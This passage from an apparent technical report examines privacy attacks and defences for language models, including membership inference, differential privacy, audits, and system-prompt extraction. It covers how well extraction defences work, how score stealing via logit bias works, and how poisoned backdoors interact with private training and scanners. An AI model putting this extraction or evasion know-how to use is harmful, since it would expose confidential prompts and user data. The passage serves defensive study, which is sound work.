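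In the experiment on OLMo 2, thirteen pairs were enough when a coin toss had decided which documents went into the training data, but the test gave the wrong answer almost every time when it compared thirteen papers with texts from another field. A whole-dataset test is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that the two sets were alike before training. A publisher could provide that evidence by randomly choosing which of its new articles to put online and withholding the rest, though the published ones might still influence what other people write.

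### What each tester could learn, and who could be harmed

A novelist whose book a developer used once would probably learn very little from a membership test. The book's length may not help much, since in the OLMo 2 experiment the part of a paper beyond the first 4,096 tokens added almost nothing to the test. A test is more likely to work for a popular book if many copies or long extracts are online, because repetition makes both membership tests and extraction more effective. A news publisher with thousands of articles is in the best position, especially if it has planted markers in them. A false positive could expose a developer to a lawsuit over text it never used, while a false negative might lead an author to drop a justified claim. A correct result can also hurt people outside the dispute. If the owner of a support forum for people with HIV proved that a company had used its posts,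 anyone with access to the model would have a new reason to look for the people who wrote them.

A patient might want to know whether a hospital used her record to train a diagnostic model. Membership inference can be easier in this case, because developers often train such models on small datasets, using each record several times, and she may have a copy of her record. A negative result should not reassure her much, though. With the 10% and 1% rates in the earlier example, it would lower the probability that the hospital used her record only from 50% to about 48%.

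The same test could help someone who wants to harm her. An employer who screened all its staff against a model trained on patients with one disease would get mostly false alarms, and might treat healthy people as ill. But an employer who had obtained her record and already thought there was a 50% chance she had the disease could become 91% sure after a positive result. The test is therefore most dangerous when used by someone who already suspects a particular person. Training the model with differential privacy would limit how much anyone could learn this way.

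A regulator could use a membership test to decide which companies to investigate, or to check a company's claim that it had retrained its model without a hospital's data. In Europe, the results could also affect whether the model counts as anonymous. The regulator should test whole collections and then demand the training records, since a flag on one person's message is usually too weak to support a finding. It would also have to hold the messages it tested, and a list of the flagged ones would identify people who had probably told the insurer about an illness. If that list leaked, those people would be worse off than if nobody had investigated.

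## What differential privacy protects and what it costs

The insurer could use differential privacy to train its chatbot on old customer messages while limiting what a membership test could reveal about any one message. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a single record can change the result of a computation. This protection does not depend on how the test works, so it also covers tests that nobody has invented yet.

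### The definition

Suppose the insurer trains the chatbot once with the customer's message about epilepsy in the data and once without it. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce any one of many models. Differential privacy requires each possible model to be about as likely with the message as without it.

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, give the standard definition. A training method *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

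*P*[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × *P*[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The privacy budget ε sets how far the two probabilities may differ. With ε = 1, one can be up to 2.7 times the other. With ε = 2 the factor is 7.4, and with ε = 8 it is almost 3,000. The term δ allows for rare results that break this limit, so it has to be very small. A draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) gives the example of a method that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's data. This method would satisfy the definition if δ were slightly larger than 1/*n*.

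The guarantee also covers anything computed from the model, including every reply the chatbot gives. Budgets add up, so ten analyses of the same data, each with ε = 0.1, use a total budget of at most 1. The guarantee doesn't stop the chatbot from learning that customers often ask about epilepsy, because it could have learned that without this customer's message.

### Training with clipped updates and noise

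DP-SGD is the usual way to train a model under this guarantee. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) combined it with a practical way to track the budget. In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to change the model's weights to predict that example better. An unusual message can have a very large gradient and so have a strong effect on the weights.

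DP-SGD first limits the length of each gradient *g* to a fixed maximum *c*:

*ĝ* = *g* × min(1, *c* ÷ ‖*g*‖)

If *c* is 1 and the customer's message has a gradient of length 5, the software divides it by 5. It leaves a gradient of length 0.8 alone. It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise, and changes the weights *w*:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* − η × (sum of all *ĝ* + noise)

Here η is the step size. The noise comes from a bell curve whose spread is proportional to *c*, the most any one message can contribute, so it hides whether a particular message was in the batch. Patterns shared by many messages still affect the model, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. This is why DP-SGD works best with very large datasets and batches.

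Each step uses up some of the budget, and an accounting method calculates the total. In *That which we call private*, Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) analysed one training setup in several ways. Simple addition gave ε = 8,421, and a more advanced method gave ε = 10. Both figures are valid upper limits for the same model, so a lower ε can result from a tighter calculation without any improvement in privacy.

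### The limit on membership tests

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership tests. Let *S* be the set of all models that would make a test flag the customer's message. If her message was in the training data, the probability of ending up with a model in *S* is the test's true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives

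TPR ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × FPR + δ

When δ is negligible, a flag can multiply the odds that her message was in the data by at most *e*<sup>ε</sup>. The table gives the highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and how sure a flag could make someone who started out 1% or 50% sure:

| Privacy budget | Highest true positive rate | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
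| ε = 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% | 73% |
| ε = 2 | 0.74% | 6.9% | 88% |
| ε = 4 | 5.5% | 35.5% | 98% |
| ε = 8 | No limit | 96.8% | 99.97% |

For ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the models that don't lead to a flag gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly more useful.

Even ε = 2 protects some people much better than others. It makes screening a large group of strangers nearly pointless. But an employer who already thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in a hospital's data could still become 88% sure. The ordinary test, with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, would have made the employer only slightly more certain, at 91%.

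Other ways of measuring the same noise can give tighter limits. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) sets the noise so that a test's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 10 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that condition alone would allow a true positive rate of up to 10.1%. A second measure of the same training runs lowered the limit to 0.92%.

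### Why tests usually find less than the limit allows

Tests on real models often find far less leakage than the formula permits. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a classifier on shopping records with ε = 10 and ran a simple membership test at a false positive rate of 5%. The formula would have allowed the test to catch every member, but the test caught only 7.8% of them. That result implies only that ε was at least 0.04.

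Much of this gap comes from the attacker the proof assumes. The guarantee has to hold even if the attacker knows every other record in the data, sees the weights after every step, and has planted a record designed to stand out. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) tested attackers with different powers and, as Steinke and colleagues summarise it, found that the standard analysis is tight against an attacker with all the powers it assumes. Someone who sees only the insurer's finished chatbot has far fewer of these powers.

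*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) shows how wide the gap can be between an algorithm's formal guarantee and the protection it gives in practice. The paper considers an attacker who knows a pool of records, each of which had an even chance of being in the training data. It constructs an algorithm that has no finite ε, yet this attacker can be right at most two-thirds of the time.

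A company that trains with ε = 8 may therefore protect its customers quite well in practice. But it has to rely on experiments to show this, and experiments can only show that a model resists the attacks someone has tried. A model that looked safe before LiRA appeared in 2021 might not have looked safe afterwards.

### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model, entirely with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (2025) called it the largest open-weight model trained this way at its release. Google used the same data as for its Gemma 2 models, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Each update used about 518,000 pieces of text to keep the noise small relative to the signal, and training ran on 2,048 chips.

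The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, rather than a person or a document. The software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Some documents also appeared up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. Applying the definition *k* times shows that, for *k* copies of the same text, ε becomes *k*ε. Seven copies would have ε = 14, which is too high for the membership formula to guarantee any meaningful protection.

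Google tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The model produced no exact or near copies, while every ordinary Gemma model Google tested produced some. This is reassuring about repetition, but a membership test can detect that a text was in the training data even if the model never repeats it.

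The loss of ability was large. Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with a GPT-2 model from 2019:

| Benchmark score | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

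Google said VaultGemma performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier. Gemma 3 performs better partly because it was trained without differential privacy and partly because its design is newer.

### What the lost ability looks like

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models made more false statements. They gave models the titles of Wikipedia articles, asked for the text, and measured what share of the models' claims the real articles supported. On science topics, the average was 39.5% for the private VaultGemma and 50.4% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 averaged 39.1%, even though the articles were written after its release.

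Private fine-tuning had smaller drawbacks, but the model also learned less from it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on science and AI that were too new to be in its original training data. On AI products new to GPT-J, support for its claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning at ε = 8, support was 31.6%, so the model had learned nothing measurable about these products. One reason may be that the noise added for privacy spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones.

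Differential privacy can prevent a model from learning common facts as well as rare ones. In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With ε = 13 or less, it failed to learn even facts that it was trained on 900 times. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for large training runs, because noise drowns out more of the signal in a small artificial dataset like the one it used. VaultGemma did learn some facts with ε = 2.

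*DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning still performs clearly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and cites losses of several points on a standard language benchmark even when only a small set of added weights is trained. But *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary training when a model learns from people's choices between replies. Its privacy guarantee covers only those choices, so if the insurer used this method on customer ratings, it would protect the ratings but not messages used in other training.

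The insurer could limit what it gives up by using private training only for the old customer messages. Its policy terms are public, so the chatbot can learn them through ordinary training or read them in its prompt. The guarantee would then cover the messages but not the data behind the model it started from, which may already have memorised other people's details.

### How companies and customers misread a guarantee

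A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy while protecting very little. NIST published its final guidelines for judging such claims in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST said the changes since the draft made the language more precise.

In their draft, Near and Darais describe ε ≤ 1 as a cautious choice that gives strong protection in most cases. They note that many products have used values up to 20, and that experiments have not always found meaningful privacy at the higher end. Comparing two values of ε also requires checking δ. In one of their examples, a company can report the same guarantee as ε = 1.45 or ε = 4.39, depending on whether it chooses a δ of 10<sup>−2</sup> or 10<sup>−20</sup>.

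According to the draft, the unit of protection is in many ways more important than ε. If the insurer's guarantee covers single messages, it limits what anyone can learn about whether a particular message was in the data. A customer who wrote 40 messages about epilepsy has much weaker protection. The insurer could instead apply the guarantee to each customer, by using only a few messages from each and adding more noise.

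Even that would leave out the customer's husband. Near and Darais point out that when one person's email describes someone else, it is unclear whose privacy is at stake, and they say that defining a unit of privacy for text is difficult or even impossible. If his wife, his doctor and his employer all wrote to the insurer about his illness, a guarantee for each writer would treat the messages as those three people's data and not as his.

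The guarantee also doesn't cover the original messages, so the noise in the chatbot's training won't protect them if a thief copies them from the insurer's files.

### Auditing a guarantee by attacking the model

A mathematical proof covers the method on paper, but a programmer may have clipped the gradients wrongly or added too little noise. Auditors can look for such mistakes by running a membership test. Ignoring δ, the limit on membership tests rearranges to

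ε ≥ ln(TPR ÷ FPR)

If the insurer promises ε = 1 but a test identifies 10% of members at a reliable false positive rate of 1%, the promise is false, because ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. Those rates are hard to measure, and doing so used to require training the model hundreds of times.

Steinke and colleagues found a way to do it with a single training run. The auditor prepares many test records, called canaries, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, she scores every canary, for example by how well the model predicts it. She guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest. If the guarantee holds and δ is negligible, the chance of guessing each coin toss correctly is at most

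*e*<sup>ε</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 1)

For ε = 2 this limit is 88%, so an auditor who makes 1,000 guesses should get at most about 881 right on average. Allowing for luck, 920 or more correct guesses would be enough to reject the claim that ε = 2 with 95% confidence. The proof's main step shows that many independent coin tosses in one run are nearly as informative as many separate runs.

Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with a proven limit of ε ≤ 4. With access to the weights throughout training, they showed that ε was at least 1.8. The canaries lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than 5%.

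An audit can disprove a privacy guarantee but can't confirm one, because a better test might have found more. This limit matters most for outsiders. *UniAud* (2025) warns that one-run audits without access to the model's internals are much less sensitive and may understate the risk. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) scores canaries by their loss alone, because stronger tests such as LiRA need extra models, which would defeat the purpose of training only once. Audits can still catch real errors. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) works out when one-run audits are feasible and describes a method that detected privacy violations in faulty software.

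A regulator can't decide to run this kind of audit after the insurer has trained its chatbot. Someone has to toss the coins before training and hide the results from whoever makes the guesses, so the insurer must cooperate from the start.

### Prompts, messages and stored embeddings

Training with differential privacy doesn't protect the system prompt or the messages customers type. The definition of differential privacy compares models trained with and without a given record, but the prompt and messages reach the model after training. VaultGemma would compute hidden states from the message about epilepsy as any other model would, and anyone who obtained those states could try to recover the customer's words.

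Applying the same definition to the message itself would leave the chatbot hardly able to answer customers' questions. With ε = 1, any given reply could be at most 2.7 times as likely after a question about epilepsy as after one about lost luggage. Methods for protecting messages must therefore offer weaker protection, such as hiding details while keeping the general meaning.

One such method is to replace words in the message at random with others of similar meaning before sending it. A little randomness would usually leave "epilepsy" in place. Adding enough randomness to hide the word might turn the question into one about asthma, and the insurer would then give the customer the wrong answer about her policy.

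Rewriting is more promising for old messages that the insurer keeps for testing or search. The insurer could train a model on them with differential privacy, have the model write artificial enquiries, and delete the originals. The artificial enquiries would have the same privacy guarantee as the model, though they might contain the errors that Ramesh and colleagues found.

For stored embeddings, the simplest protection is to add a small random number to each entry:

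φ<sub>noisy</sub>(*x*) = φ(*x*) + λ × noise

Here φ(*x*) is the embedding of text *x* and λ sets the amount of noise. Seputis and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that the right amount of noise stops vec2text from recovering most texts while search still works. The best results came at λ = 0.01, but a poor choice of λ can easily damage search.

This noise works only against tools that haven't learned to remove it, and it gives almost no formal protection. If embeddings have length 1, two of them can be up to 2 apart. Steinke and colleagues give a formula for this kind of noise, which implies that when δ is small, ε must exceed the squared distance divided by 2λ². For λ = 0.01 and the maximum distance of 2, that is 4 ÷ 0.0002, or 20,000.

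Storing each number in an embedding with only 8 bits worked about as well and needed no tuning. Seputis and colleagues measured recovery with BLEU, which scores how many short runs of words two texts share, from 0 to 100. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which is 1 when the ten top results are in the ideal order:

| Text collection | Recovery before | Recovery after | Search quality before | Search quality after |
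|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 59.1 | 19.0 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| NFCorpus (medical texts) | 63.1 | 20.7 | 0.246 | 0.245 |
| Quora (short questions) | 35.9 | 27.3 | 0.844 | 0.844 |

Quora questions, averaging about 16 tokens, are the closest to the customer's message, and they gained the least protection. Their starting score of 35.9 was low for such short texts. In another test in the study, vec2text scored 95.1 on Quora questions, so a stronger tool might recover far more text than a score of 27.3 indicates.

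A formal guarantee reduces accuracy much more. *ScoreShield* (2026) adds noise to the similarity scores that a search returns instead of to the embeddings. In one test, a Google model that used documents found by such a search answered 55.5% of questions correctly without noise and 39.4% with ε = 1. The baseline was 46.4%, which appears to be the model's score without any documents. If so, the noisy search made its answers worse than no search at all. Accuracy returned to 55.0% with ε = 100 and δ = 0.01, but an ε of 100 guarantees practically nothing. Noise on the scores also would not protect the embeddings if a thief copied the database.

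### What auditors would lose

Auditors rely on the traces that training data leave in a model, and differential privacy weakens those traces. The effect on an audit depends largely on how many training records contributed to what the auditor is looking for.

Differential privacy removes most evidence about any single record, by design. If a publisher hides one random marker in one article and accepts a 1% risk of falsely accusing a developer of training on it, the publisher would have at most about a 7.4% chance of detecting the marker in a model trained with ε = 2. The same protection would limit both a patient trying to learn whether a hospital used her record and an employer trying to find out about her illness.

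The guarantee weakens quickly for groups of records, because the combined ε for *k* records is *k*ε. A novel of 100,000 words would fill about 130 sequences in VaultGemma's training data, giving a combined ε of about 260. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out detecting a whole novel or a hospital's entire archive, though detection may still fail if the noise hides most of the signal.

Backdoors also usually depend on many examples. Private training limits the damage if an attacker plants only one. Suppose training on clean data had a 0.01% chance of producing a model with the attacker's chosen behaviour. With ε = 2, one poisoned example could raise that chance to at most 0.074%. With five poisoned examples, the combined budget is 10 and the formula no longer sets a useful limit. One of the datasets Microsoft used to test its backdoor scanner had about 1,300 examples containing the trigger.

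With that many examples, private training might still stop the model from learning the backdoor, as it stopped GPT-2 from learning facts it was trained on 900 times. There would then be no backdoor for the auditor to find. Or the model might learn the backdoor and also repeat the poisoned text, and then the scanner could work as before.

The worst result for an auditor would be a model that responds to a backdoor trigger but never reproduces it. Microsoft's scanner gets its candidate triggers from memorised training text, and Google found no memorised text in VaultGemma. Google's test sampled ordinary training data, so it doesn't show whether a phrase planted in a thousand examples would also stay hidden. Before relying on such a scanner, an auditor should plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model trained with the same privacy budget and check that the scanner finds it.

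## Restricting access to the signals that inversion needs

Differential privacy in training doesn't cover the insurer's system prompt or the customer's message. So companies protect these mainly by limiting who can see the numbers a model computes, who can question the chatbot, and who can search its stored records.

### Withholding log-probabilities

The simplest restriction is to return only text. In SODA's test on very short inputs, with 100 tokens of output, hiding the single log-probability shown for each token cut recovery from 69.0% to 16.7%. Recovery may be even lower for most chatbots, because the 16.7% figure applies to a model that always picks the most probable token, which Skapars and colleagues call uncommon in deployed systems.

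OpenAI's interface lets developers request at most 20 log-probabilities for each token, but that limit would have protected few of these short inputs. With ten tokens of output, SODA recovered 86% of the inputs from the top ten scores and 95% from the top 25.

Providers began to narrow this access after *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that two features could be combined to expose scores that the provider had not meant to show. One feature returned the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let developers raise or lower the score of any token, for example to stop a chatbot using a certain word. After the researchers reported this to OpenAI, the company stopped logit bias from affecting the top log-probabilities. The paper also showed that someone could still reconstruct the scores, at greater cost, from an interface that offered logit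 bias but no log-probabilities.

OpenAI now supports log-probabilities only when a developer turns off a model's reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. Developers can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return no log-probabilities. Support for earlier models was unreliable. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers testing GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 could get the chosen token's log-probability but often got an error when they asked for alternative tokens.

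The restriction may have little to do with inversion. OpenAI's guide gives no reason for it, and a developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* pointed out that the company's reasoning models had lacked log-probabilities since the first one, o1-preview.

Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* shows developers how to print the log-probabilities of the chosen token and its alternatives. But the developer J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Another developer found that Google's newer programming interface had no setting for log-probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). Neither post covers Gemini 4. Anthropic offers an interface for developers who use OpenAI's software. The Chinese version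 of its guide to that interface, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty.

These limits protect the insurer's customer less than they might seem to, because the provider sends log-probabilities to the insurer, which already has her message. The danger is that the insurer then shows them to someone else or stores them in a log that leaks. Some developer tools colour each word by its probability, and Skapars and colleagues warn that this could also expose information. They advise providers to make sure that agreements about user data cover log-probabilities. It would be easier for the insurer not to request them.

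An outside auditor who gets only text loses the means of checking a result. With ten tokens of output, one score per token removed SODA's false matches, which made up 48.8% of its results without scores. Auditors also need log-probabilities for the better membership tests on fine-tuned models, and developers use them to judge how confident a model is in an answer. The test that compares a chatbot's replies with replies generated under a published prompt still works, because it needs only text.

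### Protecting a system prompt

Withholding log-probabilities does little to protect a system prompt, because people can question a chatbot directly and read its replies. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, compared several defences against two automated extraction methods. They tested four small open models, using public role-playing prompts as the secrets. The table gives the range across all eight combinations:

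| Defence | Prompts recovered exactly | Similarity of meaning (1 = same) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Protective instructions around each question | 22–93% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Filter that removes prompt text from replies | 0–19% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Unreadable version of the prompt | 0–4% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper, which rewrites suspicious replies | 0–1% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard, which blocks suspicious questions | 0–1% | 0.02–0.25 |

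Protective instructions worked best on GPT-2 and hardly at all on Qwen 2.5, the model that leaked most. GPT-2 never learned to follow instructions, so the extra text may have worked by disrupting the extraction method. The filter stopped most word-for-word copies, but the remaining replies still conveyed part of the prompt's meaning.

*Just Ask* gives a better estimate of how well protective instructions work on commercial models. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast with known system prompts and measured how close the extracted text was in meaning to the original. The average similarity was 0.719 with no protective instruction. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered it by only 6.0%, to 0.676, and similarity rose slightly on Claude. A long instruction that described known extraction methods lowered the average by 18.4%, to 0.587.

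An 18.4% lower score does not mean that 18.4% fewer secrets leaked, since even texts on different subjects can have a similarity above zero.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of a more complicated product, whereas *Just Ask* changed only the instruction, so their results conflict less than they seem to. In Li and colleagues' tests, an existing extraction method did substantially worse on more complex products. Across five levels of difficulty, the system prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000 and gained tools, reasoning steps and fixed output formats. They added defences only at the fourth level, after the method's performance had begun to fall. In a separate test, hiding everything except the final answer also made extraction harder.

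The two studies also measured success differently. Li and colleagues used several measures, including shared wording, but warned that this one can mislead. In their example, a reconstruction that turned every duty into a refusal scored 84 out of 100 on one measure of shared wording, while a rough restatement of the real duties scored 27.

The insurer's chatbot has a short prompt and shows its full replies, so it would get little protection from the complexity that hindered extraction in the tests by Li and colleagues. The result from *Just Ask* is more relevant to such a product, and it gives little reason to rely on instructions.

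### Detecting extraction attempts

AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues built, reads questions before they reach the model. It first scores each question on its own, then uses embeddings to link questions in the same session that have similar meanings. Someone trying to extract a prompt often asks for the same thing in many ways, which produces a large group of linked questions. Honest users also repeat themselves when editing a text or correcting a misunderstanding, so a classifier then examines the pattern of links.

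The researchers mixed one extraction attempt with every nine ordinary questions. AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the attempts and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary questions. Against one extraction method, PromptGuard, a rival detector, caught only about 35%. AdvGuard added an average of 33 milliseconds to each question, which a customer would not notice.

In tests on multi-turn conversations, AdvGuard caught every extraction attempt and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of ordinary questions. Real extraction attempts are probably much rarer than one in ten. If the insurer's chatbot received 100,000 messages and 100 were extraction attempts, a detector with these rates would catch all 100 but also flag about 1,300 to 3,400 honest messages. AdvGuard blocks the rest of a session when it flags a pattern of questions, so a customer who kept rephrasing her question about epilepsy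 because the chatbot misunderstood it could be blocked before she got an answer.

A detector that looks for patterns across requests also needs several requests before it can find one. In *Just Ask*, 33 of 41 commercial models gave some account of their instructions after a single request. Only Grok supplied the actual wording, and about two-thirds of the models gave little more than their identity and general guidelines. Eleven models named the wrong developer, so some of the text may not have come from a system prompt. Still, a single answer could reveal the goodwill fund.

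AdvGuard's check on individual questions is meant for such cases. On its own, it caught at least 95% of attempts in five tests, but only 69% in the tests with longer conversations. Nayan and colleagues did not test people who spread their questions over several accounts, and they acknowledge that AdvGuard may miss very short sessions or unusually varied wording. AdvGuard would also block an honest auditor who questions the chatbot about its instructions, because the auditor's behavior would look much like a thief's.

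### Controls on stored embeddings

A shared search index can bypass the permissions on the original files. To prevent this, the insurer can store each embedding with the same permissions as its source text. Before the software ranks the results of an employee's search, it should exclude any that the employee isn't allowed to read. If it removes them after ranking, gaps in the list may show that relevant messages exist.

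The insurer can test this by saving an invented message under one account and searching for its exact words from another. The search should return neither the message nor a similarity score. These permissions protect against people who use the search service, but not against a thief who has copied the database.

Ordinary encryption protects the embeddings on a stolen disk or backup. It hardly slows search, because the database decrypts the embeddings when it loads them. But an intruder who controls the running database can still read them, since the software compares them in decrypted form.

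One way around this is to multiply every embedding by a secret matrix *Q* that rotates it. For any two embeddings *a* and *b*,

(*Qa*) · (*Qb*) = *a* · *b*

Rotating embeddings preserves the similarities between them, so search gives the same results at almost the same speed. An inversion tool built for the original embeddings no longer works directly on the rotated ones. But rotation is much weaker than real encryption, because an intruder can still see which customers wrote about similar things, and methods such as vec2vec rely on those similarities to translate embeddings from an unknown model.

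Homomorphic encryption is stronger because it lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. A hosting company could compare encrypted embeddings and return encrypted scores that only the insurer could open. But this makes searches slower. A search database normally uses an index to find the nearest embeddings quickly. If the hosting company can't see which embeddings are close, it can't use an index in the usual way and may have to compare the query with every embedding.

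Comparing a query with 200,000 embeddings of 1,536 numbers each takes about 307 million multiplications. An ordinary processor can do this in a fraction of a second on unencrypted numbers, but encrypted arithmetic is usually several orders of magnitude slower. At four bytes per number, the embeddings take up about 1.2 gigabytes, so an insurer with a database this size can more simply search them on its own server and send only encrypted backups to an outside company.

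Deleting a message can leave its embedding behind because the two are often stored in different systems. The insurer should label each embedding with the identity of its source message, so that deleting the message also deletes the embedding. Some databases only mark an entry as deleted and erase it later, and backups can keep it even longer. If the insurer encrypts each customer's data with a separate key, it can make the backup copies unreadable by destroying that customer's key. To check that deletion works, the insurer can store an invented message, delete it, and then look for its embedding in the live database and a restored backup.

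### What open weights change

Some controls work only while people use a model through a provider. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy and read every log-probability and hidden state it computes. They can also query that copy as often as they like without triggering a detector. The developer can't undo this by changing its interface, because the copies run on other people's machines.

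Open weights let a thief test guesses about other people's conversations, as SODA does, though the weights do not expose the conversations themselves. Skapars and colleagues therefore advise providers to avoid exposing weights where possible. Following that advice would also prevent outsiders from using Microsoft's backdoor scanner, which needs the model's files.

A thief can also use an open embedding model to train an inversion tool on his own computers, without paying a provider that might notice unusual activity. Controls on the insurer's own database still matter, because the tool is useless without embeddings to invert. If the insurer runs an open language model itself, it can also filter replies and look for extraction attempts, but it has to set up those protections instead of relying on a provider.

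### Auditing without reading the messages

An auditor looking for harmful requests might not need messages, log-probabilities or hidden states. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges requests from the activity of the graphics processors running the model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain small networks called experts, and the model uses only a few experts in each of those layers to process a token. Different requests therefore use the experts in different proportions, and the number of processor threads assigned to each expert shows how much work it received.

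RouteScan measures this while the model reads the request. For each layer, it calculates every expert's share of the work:

*p<sub>e</sub>* = *n<sub>e</sub>* ÷ Σ*<sub>j</sub>* *n<sub>j</sub>*

Here *n<sub>e</sub>* is the total load on expert *e* over the whole request. The totals omit the order of the words and which experts were chosen for each token. RouteScan combines these shares with measures of how evenly the load is spread, and a simple classifier turns them into a risk score.

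Lv and colleagues tested four open models on two kinds of processor. They trained the classifier on several collections of harmful requests and tested it on a collection not used in training. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart with nearly the same phrasing. The AUC ranged from 0.919 to 0.9985, and accuracy from about 85% to 98%. Accuracy was about 85% to 99% on requests disguised to get past safety training in ways that were not in the classifier's training data.

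These results concern the request, not the model's behaviour. RouteScan finishes measuring before the model writes a reply, so it can't show whether the model refused. It also wouldn't show a regulator whether the insurer had told its chatbot to hide the goodwill fund.

False alarms would weaken the privacy benefit too, because someone might have to read every flagged message to find the few harmful ones.

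To test whether the processor data exposed private information, the researchers created medical requests from synthetic clinical notes and trained a tool to reconstruct the requests from the data. The tool's token F1 was only 16%, and it recovered no name, identifier, date or medical condition exactly. A language model checked 54 reconstructions for paraphrased sensitive facts and found no correct ones.

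The data still contained a weak clue about cancer. A separate classifier, tested on kinds of medical scenario it had not trained on, identified cancer-related requests with an AUC of 0.746. Of the requests it flagged with at least 90% confidence, about 52% concerned cancer, compared with 31% of all requests. The classifier is too unreliable to establish a diagnosis, but an insurer or employer could still misuse it.

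Lv and colleagues tested only certain inversion methods, on synthetic requests, and they note that other researchers have already used similar processor signals to infer sensitive information. Embeddings also looked fairly safe until vec2text inverted them. A provider that gave auditors more detailed data, such as the experts used for each token, could not rely on RouteScan's result to show that its users' messages were safe.

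## Who should hold inversion tools

Hiding log-probabilities and blocking suspicious questions keep out honest auditors as well as thieves, so someone has to decide who may use inversion tools despite these restrictions. The candidates differ in whether they need inversion, what harm they could do with it, how well they can run it, and who checks on them.

| | Need for inversion | Possible misuse | Ability to run it | Who checks them |
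|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Low for prompts, real for training data | Choosing weak tests | High | Regulators and auditors, if they get access |
| Accredited auditors | High without company records | Keeping or selling recovered text | Depends on access and skill | Whoever accredits them |
| Regulators | Low if they can order records | Surveillance | Often need outside experts | Courts |
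| Courts | Very low | Exposing bystanders | Through experts | Higher courts |
| Affected people | High if a company won't answer | Testing someone else's record | Low | Hardly anyone |
| Everyone | Varies | All of these | Varies | Nobody |

### Developers

The provider behind the insurer's chatbot doesn't need inversion to read the customer's message, because the message arrived as text. Any company that relayed it may have kept a copy too. In an experiment reported in *Un chercheur sème 2 millions de « canaris »*, an article on the French site Developpez, a researcher put two million tracking codes and invented identifiers into prompts sent to various AI services. The researcher found that many routers, hosts and other intermediaries recorded prompts in breach of privacy policies. Someone who wanted to read strangers' prompts could learn more by running such a relay than by using inversion.

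A developer can't tell from logs how much a finished model has retained from its training data. It has to attack its own model to find out. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes a library that Meta built for this purpose and made public. The library includes membership inference, extraction and reconstruction attacks.

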